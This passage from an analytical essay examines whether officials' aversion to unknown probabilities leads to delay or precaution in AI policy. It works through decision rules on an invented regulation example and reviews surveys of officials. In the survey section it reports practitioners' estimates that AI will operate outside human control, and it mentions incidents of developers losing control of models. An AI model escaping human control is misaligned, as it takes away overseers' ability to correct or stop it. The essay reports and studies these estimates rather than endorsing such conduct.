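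This does not show that officials like ambiguity, because the numbers may also have made the raid look more dangerous. The version in words described harm to civilians as "unlikely", while the version in numbers gave it a 35% chance. According to a review that Friedman and colleagues cite, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The officials did see a scale ranking the phrases, but without percentages. Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so even the officials who saw numbers did not have known probabilities. Advisers on AI could run into the same problem if they replace "a small chance" with "5%", because ministers may react to how large the risk now seems rather than to the greater precision.

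Numbers caused a different problem when officials made the estimates themselves. The group of 208 answered 35 questions about world affairs, some with words and some with percentages. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers and were less accurate, although the gap was not significant among the better half of the forecasters. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty. Both results are relevant to ambiguity aversion, although neither measures it. Officials who are too sure of their estimates may not notice the ambiguity they are thought to dislike.

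*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that officials respond to ambiguity. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each case stated a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. It also said whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each of these at random. The table shows average support for gathering more information before deciding, on a seven-point scale.

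| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When further study could change the estimate, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. That is sensible unless the delay does too much harm. In the right-hand column, officials had little to gain from waiting, yet disagreement raised support for delay by 0.7 points. This looks like ambiguity avoidance, and it is the finding here most relevant to AI, where experts may keep disagreeing however long ministers wait.

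Waiting could also be reasonable, because an official might want time to ask the analysts why they disagree, even if nobody expects new evidence. President Obama asked this during the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Morell explained that the agency's failure over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more intelligence in the autumn of 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and he ordered the raid although his advisers still disagreed. One case is weak evidence about officials in general, but it shows that a leader can judge whether waiting is still useful while advisers dispute the odds.

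Surveys like these measure what officials say about fictional cases, where a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that such surveys are better at showing whether information matters than how much it would matter in a real decision.

### How far this carries to AI policy

The Paris bets were worth roughly 50 cents each on average, because a participant had one chance in 50 of playing for real money and then about an even chance of winning €50. An official who decides on AI policy wins no prize, and other people bear most of the losses. It is unknown whether that makes ambiguity matter more or less to the official.

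The Paris and Berlin experiments also tested only gains at roughly even odds, while an AI catastrophe is an unlikely loss. The nearest evidence from professionals comes from Hogarth and Kunreuther, who had actuaries price insurance with known and with ambiguous probabilities. When a loss was unlikely, their prices showed aversion to ambiguity. This task is more relevant than a bet on cards because it was close to the actuaries' real work. But insurers have a special reason for caution, because if they get one probability wrong they may lose money on thousands of policies at once. A regulator who sets one rule for the whole AI industry is in a similar position, unlike a minister who decides whether to fund a single research project.

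Most public decisions also pass through committees, where discussion could strengthen or weaken individual attitudes. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) found that talking to others had no effect on people's choices when they had no incentive to persuade one another. Members of a government committee usually do have such an incentive, so the finding may not apply to them. Most of the study's subjects were neutral towards ambiguity to begin with, which is another reason not to assume that everyone on a committee is averse.

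Officials also make many decisions, which can partly cancel out the ambiguity in each. Suppose someone holds two bets on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, one on red and one on black, and a coin toss decides which bet counts. If *p* is the chance of drawing red, the chance of winning is ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½, whatever the mix. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports an experiment on this effect in which about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their separate choices as a single problem, while the other half considered each choice alone. A government might similarly combine a measure that pays off if AI progress is fast with one that pays off if it is slow. Officials who assess the two separately would find both ambiguous and might reject both.

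The unknown urn can become the better choice when a person can revise the bet. Suppose the person bets twice and puts the first ball back before the second draw. If every mix of colours is equally likely, the colour drawn first has about a two-in-three chance of coming up again. The person can use that information in the second bet, whereas the chance with the known urn is always one half. A ministry that tries a new method of screening AI models for a year could benefit in the same way, but only if it can find out which dangerous models the method missed. The argument fails where the first mistake could be irreversible.

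Even if none of these differences mattered, it would still be unclear whether choices between urns predict how officials behave at work. Berger and Bosetti call the evidence for such a link "relatively scarce". They mention a few studies that connect such choices to behaviour outside the laboratory, including one on which technology people in Peru chose to use. But they believed their experiment was the first to measure policymakers' ambiguity attitudes, and they did not compare participants' bets with those participants' positions in the climate talks. They also note that people may behave differently in a field they know well, as Heath and Tversky's students did.

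No published experiment seems to have given these bets to officials who work on AI, or to any other group of politicians or civil servants since the Paris experiment. Going by the Paris results, perhaps half or slightly more of the officials who work on AI would avoid the urn with unknown odds. Their choices about AI policy are much harder to predict, because the urn experiments always offered an option with known odds and AI policy seldom does.

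## Does ambiguity aversion lead to delay or to precaution?

An official deciding whether to adopt new AI regulations does not know how likely a catastrophe is under the current ones, how well the new ones would work, or what they would cost. Disliking ambiguity does not determine which of these unknowns to avoid. Economists have proposed several exact decision rules for cases where probabilities are unknown. Applied to the same facts, some lead to delay and others to strict precaution.

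### One decision under five rules

The following example is invented, including its numbers. A minister must choose a policy for the next ten years: keep the current rules, require a licence for every powerful AI model, or ban such models. Under the current rules AI brings benefits worth 20 (the unit could be billions of dollars), but there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Licensing lowers the benefits to 12 and the chance of catastrophe to a fifth of *p*. A ban removes both the benefits and the danger. The expected values are:

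- current rules: 20 − 1000*p*
- licensing: 12 − 1000 × *p*/5 = 12 − 200*p*
- ban: 0

The minister's advisers agree only that *p* is between 0.1% and 10%.

| | Value if *p* = 0.1% | Value if *p* = 0.5% | Value if *p* = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 19 | 15 | −80 | 80 |
| Licensing | 11.8 | 11 | −8 | 8 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Under the expected value rule, the minister chooses one probability and then the policy with the highest expected value at that probability. The current rules are best when *p* is below 1%, as at 0.5%, licensing is best from 1% to 6%, and the ban is best above 6%. Choosing that probability is difficult. The ordinary midpoint of the range is 5.05%, which favours licensing. But 1% is also a kind of midpoint, since it is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, and at 1% licensing and the current rules tie.

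The maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989, does without a single probability. The minister finds each policy's lowest expected value across the whole range and chooses the policy for which that lowest value is highest. In symbols, a policy *a* scores

min E*ₚ*[*u*(*a*)], taken over every *p* in *C*

where *C* is the set of probabilities considered possible and *u*(*a*) is the value of the result. The lowest values here are −80, −8 and 0, so the minister bans powerful models.

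Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about preferences. The one that expresses the dislike of ambiguity is that someone who likes two uncertain prospects equally must like a mixture of them at least as much. Mixing can cancel out some of the ambiguity, as it does with bets on red and black.

Weisbach illustrates the maxmin rule's caution with a coin whose chance of heads is anywhere from 40% to 60%. A bet on either heads or tails costs $50 and pays $110 if it wins. At least one of the two bets must be favourable, but each loses $6 on average in its worst case. A person who applies the rule to each bet separately therefore refuses both, even though taking them together would win $10 for certain. A milder version of the rule also gives some weight to the best case. Under this version, the minister in the invented example would keep the current rules if the worst case had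 a weight below about 9%, choose licensing if the weight was between about 9% and 60%, and choose the ban if it was higher.

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes account of the whole range. The minister gives each possible *p* a weight, μ(*p*), according to how plausible it seems, and then applies a curve, φ, on which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A policy's score is

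Σ μ(*p*) × φ(expected value at *p*)

The more sharply the curve bends, the more averse the minister is to ambiguity. If it is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected value. Suppose the minister gives a weight of 96% to *p* = 0.1% and 4% to *p* = 10%. To simplify the arithmetic, replace the curve with a bent line on which every point below zero counts *k* times. The current rules then score 0.96 × 19 − 0.04 × 80*k*, or about 18.2 − 3.2*k*. Licensing scores about 11.3 − 0.3*k*, and the ban scores 0. The current rules are best when *k* = 1 (no ambiguity aversion), licensing is best when *k* = 3, and the ban is best when *k* = 40.

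Minimax regret compares each policy with the one that would have been best. If *p* is 10%, the ban is best, so the current rules have a regret of 80 and licensing has a regret of 8. If *p* is 0.1%, the current rules are best, so the ban has a regret of 19 and licensing has a regret of 7.2. The minister chooses licensing because its largest regret is 8, compared with 19 for the ban and 80 for the current rules.

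Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* treats the existing policy as the default. As Bewley (2011) restates the rule in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, a person leaves the status quo only for an option with a higher expected value under every probability considered. The minister therefore keeps the current rules, because they are better than either alternative if *p* is 0.1%, even though both alternatives are better whenever *p* is above 2%.

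So a minister who dislikes unknown probabilities might ban powerful models, license them or do nothing, depending on the form the dislike takes.

### What officials fall back on

Under Bewley's rule, the minister would keep whichever policy was already in force. They would keep existing licensing because having no licences is worse when *p* is above 1% and a ban is worse when *p* is below 6%. They would also keep an existing ban, because licensing is worse than a ban when *p* is 10%.

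*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) explains how Bewley's rule relates to maxmin. If one option is better under every probability, a person can convince others that it is right, and both rules select it. The rules differ when the better option depends on the probability. Bewley's rule then keeps the status quo. The maxmin rule follows from a principle the paper calls "Caution", which says that a person should choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless there is a compelling reason to prefer the uncertain one.

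When the status quo is also the certain option, the two rules lead to the same choice. Someone who has $50 and is offered a bet on the weighted coin keeps the $50 under either rule. This may be one reason people readily associate ambiguity aversion with inaction. In the invented example, the status quo is the uncertain option and the ban is the certain one, so the rules lead to opposite choices.

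Gilboa and colleagues accept that Caution is a demanding principle and that the maxmin rule is extreme. One remedy they discuss is to apply the rule to a narrower set of probabilities than the evidence allows. But the decision then depends heavily on where that range ends. The maxmin rule favours licensing if the highest probability the minister takes seriously is 5%, but favours the ban if it is 7%. Experts who cannot agree on *p* are unlikely to agree on this upper limit.

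Drug regulation shows how much the existing rules matter. Weisbach describes work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who found that the US Food and Drug Administration is strongly biased against approving drugs with uncertain effects. Patients cannot buy a new drug until the agency approves it, so favouring the status quo means precaution. Where AI developers need no approval to release a model, the same bias means not intervening.

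Falling back on the status quo can be sensible if somebody chose it for good reasons. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) give the example of an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension. The employer's default rate may reflect what suits most people, so following it may be wiser than guessing. This argument is weaker for AI, because rules that predate a technology contain little information about how to govern it.

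### Ambiguity about the remedy

The maxmin rule favoured the ban partly because the example treated the ban's cost as known. Suppose a ban might cost up to 100, perhaps because it would block important medical research. Its worst case is then −100, and the maxmin rule favours licensing, whose worst case is −8. If licensing might also fail to reduce the danger at all, its worst case becomes 12 − 1000 × 10% = −88. The worst cases are now −80 for the current rules, −88 for licensing and −100 for the ban, so the minister keeps the current rules. The minister's attitude to ambiguity is the same throughout, and the choice changes only because there is more ambiguity about the remedies.

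Climate economists have found the same pattern in more detailed models. TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes one such model, by Peixin Liu and colleagues, who used the smooth model to calculate how far a government should cut emissions below what they would otherwise be.

| What the government is averse to ambiguity about | Best cut in emissions |
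|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% |
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 56.93% |
| How much economic damage warming does | 54.11% |
| What cutting emissions costs | 48.79% |

Liu and colleagues chose the strength of the aversion themselves, so the directions of these changes are more informative than their sizes. Beliefs could matter much more than aversion. If the decision maker thought others were overstating climate change or its damage, the best cut could fall sharply or disappear.

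Minimax regret favoured a much stricter climate policy in another study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), which compared policies across 100 models of the climate and economy. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years sooner than the policy that maximised expected welfare with every model weighted equally. It was stricter because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

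Whether minimax regret favours strict or weak AI rules depends on which models the analysts include. It would favour strict rules if the worst plausible outcome of weak rules were a catastrophe and the worst outcome of strict rules were some lost income. It could favour weak rules if the analysts also included futures in which strict rules prevent AI from curing major diseases.

These studies calculate what people should do if they follow a given rule, whereas *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) tested what a representative sample of 1,500 Spaniards actually did. Each participant belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. Members could secretly pay into a common pot to make the safe more secure. Some participants were told that a large enough pot prevented the theft 9 times in 10 and that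 the amount needed was equally likely to be €5 or €10. For others, one or both of these facts were ambiguous. They read that a large enough pot worked "at least" 8 times in 10, that the amount needed was either €5 or €10 with no odds given, or both.

On average, ambiguity made no difference to how much participants paid. Those who knew all the odds paid about €2.75 each, and the averages in the three ambiguous versions were within about 10 cents of that. People who follow the maxmin rule should instead pay more when the facts are ambiguous. If they do not know the odds of needing €10, they should assume that they will need it and regard a pot of €5 as useless.

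The researchers also measured each person's ambiguity aversion separately, using bets on green and red apples. The more averse participants paid slightly less into the pot, which is the opposite of precaution, though the effect was only just statistically significant. This may be because they saw paying as a gamble, since the money would be wasted if the others paid too little.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change. Participants were never told that any odds were unknown, so some may not have noticed. Even when the odds were known, the average payment was high enough to bring a group's pot above €10, so most groups had already covered the worst case. The participants were also members of the public protecting €5, so the result is weak evidence about officials.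 But it does count against assuming that ambiguity will frighten people into paying for protection.

### When is it worth waiting?

Postponing a step that is hard to undo lets a person choose differently after learning more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value", and it can justify waiting even for someone who doesn't dislike ambiguity.

The three invented policies can show when option value justifies delay. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and the benefits and dangers arise evenly over the ten years. The average of *p* is then 5.05%, so on average the current rules are worth −30.5, licensing is worth 1.9 and the ban is worth 0. A minister who had to choose permanently today would pick licensing. Now suppose a study will reveal which value of *p* is correct.

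- If the study takes one year and the current rules stay in force meanwhile, that year is worth −3.05 on average. The minister can then choose the best policy for the other nine years. That is worth 17.1 if *p* is 0.1% and 0 if it is 10%, an average of 8.55. Waiting is worth 5.5 in total, which is better than permanent licensing.
- If the study takes five years, those years are worth −15.25, and the better choice afterwards adds only 4.75. Waiting is worth −10.5, which is far worse than permanent licensing.
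- If the study takes one year and the minister can license models in the meantime and repeal the law afterwards, the total is 0.19 + 8.55, or about 8.7. This is better than waiting.

So delay made sense only when the study was quick and the law was permanent. Governments can repeal laws more easily than they can reverse a catastrophe, although a law may do harm that outlasts its repeal, for example by causing companies to close or move abroad.

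Irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews climate models that include tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In one model, including five interacting tipping points raised the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon emissions nearly eightfold, because cutting emissions might still prevent or delay them. Once a tipping point has passed, the benefit of cutting emissions can fall abruptly, since it is too late to prevent that harm. These models assume that the probabilities are known, so the result does not depend on ambiguity aversion.

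Waiting also has no option value if the evidence never arrives. Weisbach describes Alan Sanstad's assessment that 30 years of huge efforts in energy modelling failed to narrow the range of predictions. The US Environmental Protection Agency used a model that represented more than 15,000 power plants, but the model's emissions forecasts were badly wrong because they did not account for the shift to natural gas that followed fracking. When researchers ran the best energy models on the same data to estimate the carbon price needed for a certain cut in emissions, the estimates differed by a factor of five. An official who postpones a decision on AI until the science is settled should be able to say which study could settle it, and roughly when.

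Sometimes officials can learn faster by acting. Charles Manski, whose work Weisbach also summarises, proposes that an agency approve a random share of applications that look alike. Suppose that approving a whole group of products would gain 10 if they are good and lose 10 if they are bad. Approving all or none of them risks a regret of 10. Approving half limits the regret to 5, and comparing the two halves shows the agency whether the products are good. This approach could suit AI tools that do limited, visible harm, such as software that screens job applicants. It would not suit a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, because approving half of such models does not halve the worst outcome.

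### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Ellsberg thought ambiguity aversion could be reasonable because thoughtful people kept the preference after seeing that it violated Savage's axioms. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a similar test and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that people would be embarrassed by the preference if they saw where it leads when they decide in stages and learn new information along the way.

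One example uses an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone averse to ambiguity would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a known chance of two-thirds, than on "black or yellow". Suppose this person bets on "red or yellow". A ball is drawn, and they are told it is not yellow and allowed to switch from red to black. The chance of black is now between one-third and 1, while the chance of red is between 0 and two-thirds. Under the maxmin rule the person switches to black, ending up with "black or yellow", the bet they had rejected. Someone who foresaw this might pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow. The equivalent for a ministry would be refusing a free safety test because the result might upset its plans.

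People can avoid this reversal by sticking to their original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this creates another problem, because their choices can then depend on money they have already spent. Suppose people can pay in advance to add a prize for yellow. Those who pay plan to bet on red, and those who don't pay plan to bet on black. When both groups learn that the ball is not yellow, they have the same information and the same possible prizes, but they still bet on different colours.

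Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet often knows more about it or can influence the result. They think people then wrongly apply this habit to urns that nobody has rigged. They cite Halevy's experiment in support, but later results make this argument less convincing, because actuaries handled two-stage lotteries well and were still averse to ambiguity.

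The distinction between rigged and unrigged bets is still useful for AI. Even by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's standards, a regulator is right to be cautious when a company may be withholding what it knows. But when nobody knows the answer, as with whether people could control a superintelligent system, they would regard extra caution about the unknown probability as a mistake. Their view would still allow an official to take strong precautions, because even a small probability of a vast loss can justify a large expense.

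Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue by contrast that satisfying the axioms can be irrational. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine would prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official could satisfy the axioms by making up a probability and acting on it, but would then have to explain to bereaved parents why he or she chose that number and not another. The paper makes the same argument about a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. If the best decision is different at 90% and at 20%, and experts disagree, the government cannot justify a war by picking 90% and acting as if it knew.

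Gilboa and colleagues argue more broadly that consistency is only one part of being rational. A person who remains certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, satisfies the axioms perfectly. Beliefs also need support from evidence, and sometimes the evidence does not support any single probability. Officials must then compromise, either by keeping to a default or by guarding against the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that keeping to a default can excuse a bias towards the status quo, and that the worst-case rule violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which they find very reasonable. Under this principle, someone who would buy a house whichever party wins the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

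In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that the standard theory does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Critics of ambiguity aversion have shown that it can produce inconsistent decisions, and its defenders have shown that consistent decisions can rest on invented numbers. The second problem is hard to avoid for a minister with a probability range of 0.1% to 10%, because choosing 0.5% rather than 5% changes the policy.

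Courts can make the problem worse by demanding a justification that nobody can give. The American officials who had no reliable way to count a lizard species decided not to list it as endangered, and a court rejected their decision as arbitrary. Adrian Vermeule, writing in the journal issue that Weisbach introduces, points out that listing the species would have been just as arbitrary. He argues that courts should let agencies choose in such cases, because not deciding is also a choice.

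Whether officials should act on their own dislike of ambiguity when they decide for others is a separate question. Al-Najjar argues that citizens should want government agencies to follow the standard theory and not copy the public's mistakes. This argument is persuasive if officials' aversion comes from a fear of blame, because acting on it would then protect the official and not the public. It is less persuasive if citizens would, on reflection, still want extra protection against unknown dangers, because the official would then be carrying out their wishes.

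Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly exclude minimax regret and Bewley's rule from their criticisms. Their charge of inconsistency therefore does not apply to an official who keeps the current AI rules because no alternative is better under every plausible probability. But to justify this under Bewley's rule, the official needs more than a general appeal to uncertainty. For each proposed alternative, they have to identify a probability they consider possible at which it would be worse than the current rules. If there is no such probability for one of the alternatives, Bewley's rule requires the official to adopt a change.

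## What do officials believe about AI risk?

An official who keeps the current AI rules because the odds are unknown must have some idea of which odds are possible, but researchers have seldom asked officials what they think those odds are. The most detailed answers come from a survey of American national security practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published in September 2026. Most respondents put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at one in ten or higher, and some added that the government had no way to act on a warning. Not knowing the odds is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle to action for such practitioners.

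### Who answered the national security survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 70 questions, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It drew 111 respondents from 350 invitations. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of this group, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. It also included former under secretaries and retired generals. The rest were outside experts, such as academics and technologists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many respondents were still in government.

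These respondents probably know more about AI policy than most officials do, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They may also be more worried. The institute found them through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who already consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns on the subject and in October 2025 hosted a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. Officials who distrust such campaigns may have been less willing to take part. All the respondents were based in the United States, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

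The survey also closed just before several alarming disclosures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, six days after the last response, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents over the next two weeks. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described growing concern among American lawmakers that developers were losing control of their models. The same respondents might give higher figures now.

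### Losing control and catastrophe

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%.

It is not entirely clear what event they had in mind. The full report describes it as AI operating outside human control, which could include a runaway program that engineers shut down an hour later. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it", which would be far worse.

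Asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 40% gave at least 5%. Answers from 1% to just under 5% were more common. A majority put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. A typical respondent therefore thought that losing control of AI by 2036 was several times as likely as a catastrophe by 2050. This makes sense if respondents expected most losses of control to be limited or temporary, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording in the press release.

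At least half of the respondents thought the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years was no higher than one in three, but the institute misreported this when publicising the survey. Its press release said that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control in that time, which mistakes a probability for a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. A minister who relied on either summary would be badly misinformed about what the respondents believed.

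Some evidence also suggests that respondents were not used to giving numbers of this kind. The researchers asked for the dates by which respondents thought human-level AI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to arrive. The median 50% date was 2032. But 17 of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 50% date earlier than their 10% date, and another two gave all three dates backwards. They may have misread an unfamiliar question, but people who had thought hard about their forecasts would probably have noticed the mistake. In Friedman and colleagues' earlier experiment, officials gave more extreme and less accurate answers when they used percentages instead of words, which is another reason for caution.

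### Is the risk above their own limit?

The survey's most widely repeated finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This comes close to testing for bad decisions by comparing officials' choices with their own beliefs and values, although the finding is weaker than it sounds.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a chance of 20% or more. A further 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

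Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about the probability of a catastrophe. Of those, 25 (45%) put the probability in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) put both in the same range, and 22 (39%) put the probability in a lower range. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, less than a third of everyone who took the survey. The 9 who chose the same range twice might be slightly above or below their limit. The report's foreword nevertheless says that "a majority of respondents" are at or above their limit.

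Carrying on as before seems hard to justify by the standards of the 25 who were clearly above their limit, but they would not necessarily be satisfied by any particular policy. They may think the danger is unacceptable and also that every available remedy is useless or would give the lead to a less careful country. The question about limits mentioned the benefits of AI leadership but did not offer a measure that would reduce the danger with stated drawbacks, so nobody can say whether delay is paralysis.

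Nobody can apply the test to the 24% who would not name a limit. Some of them may have been avoiding an uncomfortable choice, and others may have had a reasonable objection to expressing millions of deaths as an acceptable percentage.

### Acting on a warning

Waiting for clearer evidence makes more sense if a warning is likely to come in time and somebody is ready to act on it. Respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI reached human level, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident.

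Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents "were clear" that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign that control is slipping. This conclusion comes from optional written comments, and the researchers do not say how many people made the point. They used language models to help find themes in the comments, then read the full answers to check. The comments they quote include a complaint about "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use" of AI and a prediction that safety would keep taking "a back seat" to rapid deployment. Neither directly describes what would happen after a warning. One respondent expected signals but wondered whether officials would be "sufficiently prepared for the larger event". The comments are good evidence that some experienced people see this gap, but not that most do.

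In a multiple-choice question about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, 48% chose laws and regulations, and 38% chose coordination between government and business. Only the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity were asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went further in cyberspace than they had intended, and their confidence was low. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

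Despite these worries, only 32% of respondents favoured safety over speed in AI development, while 29% favoured speed and 38% preferred a balance. Support for particular measures was stronger. About three-quarters rated the testing of models as effective against catastrophic risks, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI. Fewer respondents, 44%, considered international coordination effective. Only 10% would prioritise developing AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the combination that leading companies are pursuing.

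### Local officials and legislators

Older surveys found that officials wanted AI regulated before they felt they understood it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, probably partly because ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Just over half of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Heath and Tversky showed that people avoid bets when they feel ignorant, but these officials still favoured new rules, although it is much easier to express support in a survey than to write a law.

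State legislators gave similar answers earlier. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129, in 44 states. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. There was less agreement on more specific questions. Only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred something looser. The response rate was about 2%, so the sample may not represent legislators in general, though it resembled them in sex, chamber and length of service.

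Jacobson and colleagues also studied how several state laws passed. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied there was any racial bias to correct. The sponsors dropped that requirement but kept one for public access to the software's data and documents, and the bill passed unanimously. A 2021 Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperated more easily when they discussed AI's unknown consequences in general terms than when they discussed a specific harm that already divided the parties. Vagueness about the danger therefore seems to have helped these legislators act, at least on modest measures.

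The available figures for Britain are older or less direct. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which the polling company YouGov carried out, found that 44% of members of parliament were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that the sample was just over 100 MPs and that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI.

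By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed a statement that calls superintelligence an extinction risk and demands binding regulation, according to the campaign group ControlAI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of the campaign, adds that 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment requiring a minister to report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. The signatories were politicians the campaign had persuaded, and their signatures don't show whether they think extinction is 1% or 50% likely. The government has been less definite. When a peer asked in February 2026 when superintelligence would arrive, a minister replied that there was "considerable debate" and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to parliamentary records republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

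Evidence from the European Union is thinner still. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024. They invited 203 people and 29 took part, but only five in each round worked for the European Commission or Parliament. In the first round, 18% of the whole panel thought AI would pose extreme risks within two decades, and several said nearer harms worried them more than existential ones. The panel also tended to think the policies it most wanted, such as greater citizen participation, were less likely to happen. If officials share that pessimism, they may not bother to propose measures they believe in. A larger survey by the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) had 327 respondents to its French-language version, but they included researchers, think tanks and campaigners as well as European civil servants.

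Surveys in the US Congress have mostly covered topics other than AI risk. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a combination of federal and state regulation, but this doesn't measure how dangerous they think AI is. For *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 blog post, an AI model searched for every member's public statements about AI and found no substantial quotes from 151 of them. It may have missed some, and public silence is weak evidence of what a politician believes. Members who do speak about AI have varied worries. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members at an April 2026 roundtable raised fake pornography, leaks of government data through chatbots, and military AI that might refuse to kill.

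### Are unknown odds the obstacle?

How much the odds matter depends on the decision officials face. Suppose a plan for shutting down runaway AI systems is worth having if the chance of losing control within ten years is at least 10%. In the national security survey, 87% of respondents put the chance that high. They disagree about whether it is closer to 15% or 75%, but they should want the plan either way. If officials with these beliefs don't prepare one, they must have a reason other than the odds, such as doubt that it would work or a lack of authority to order it.

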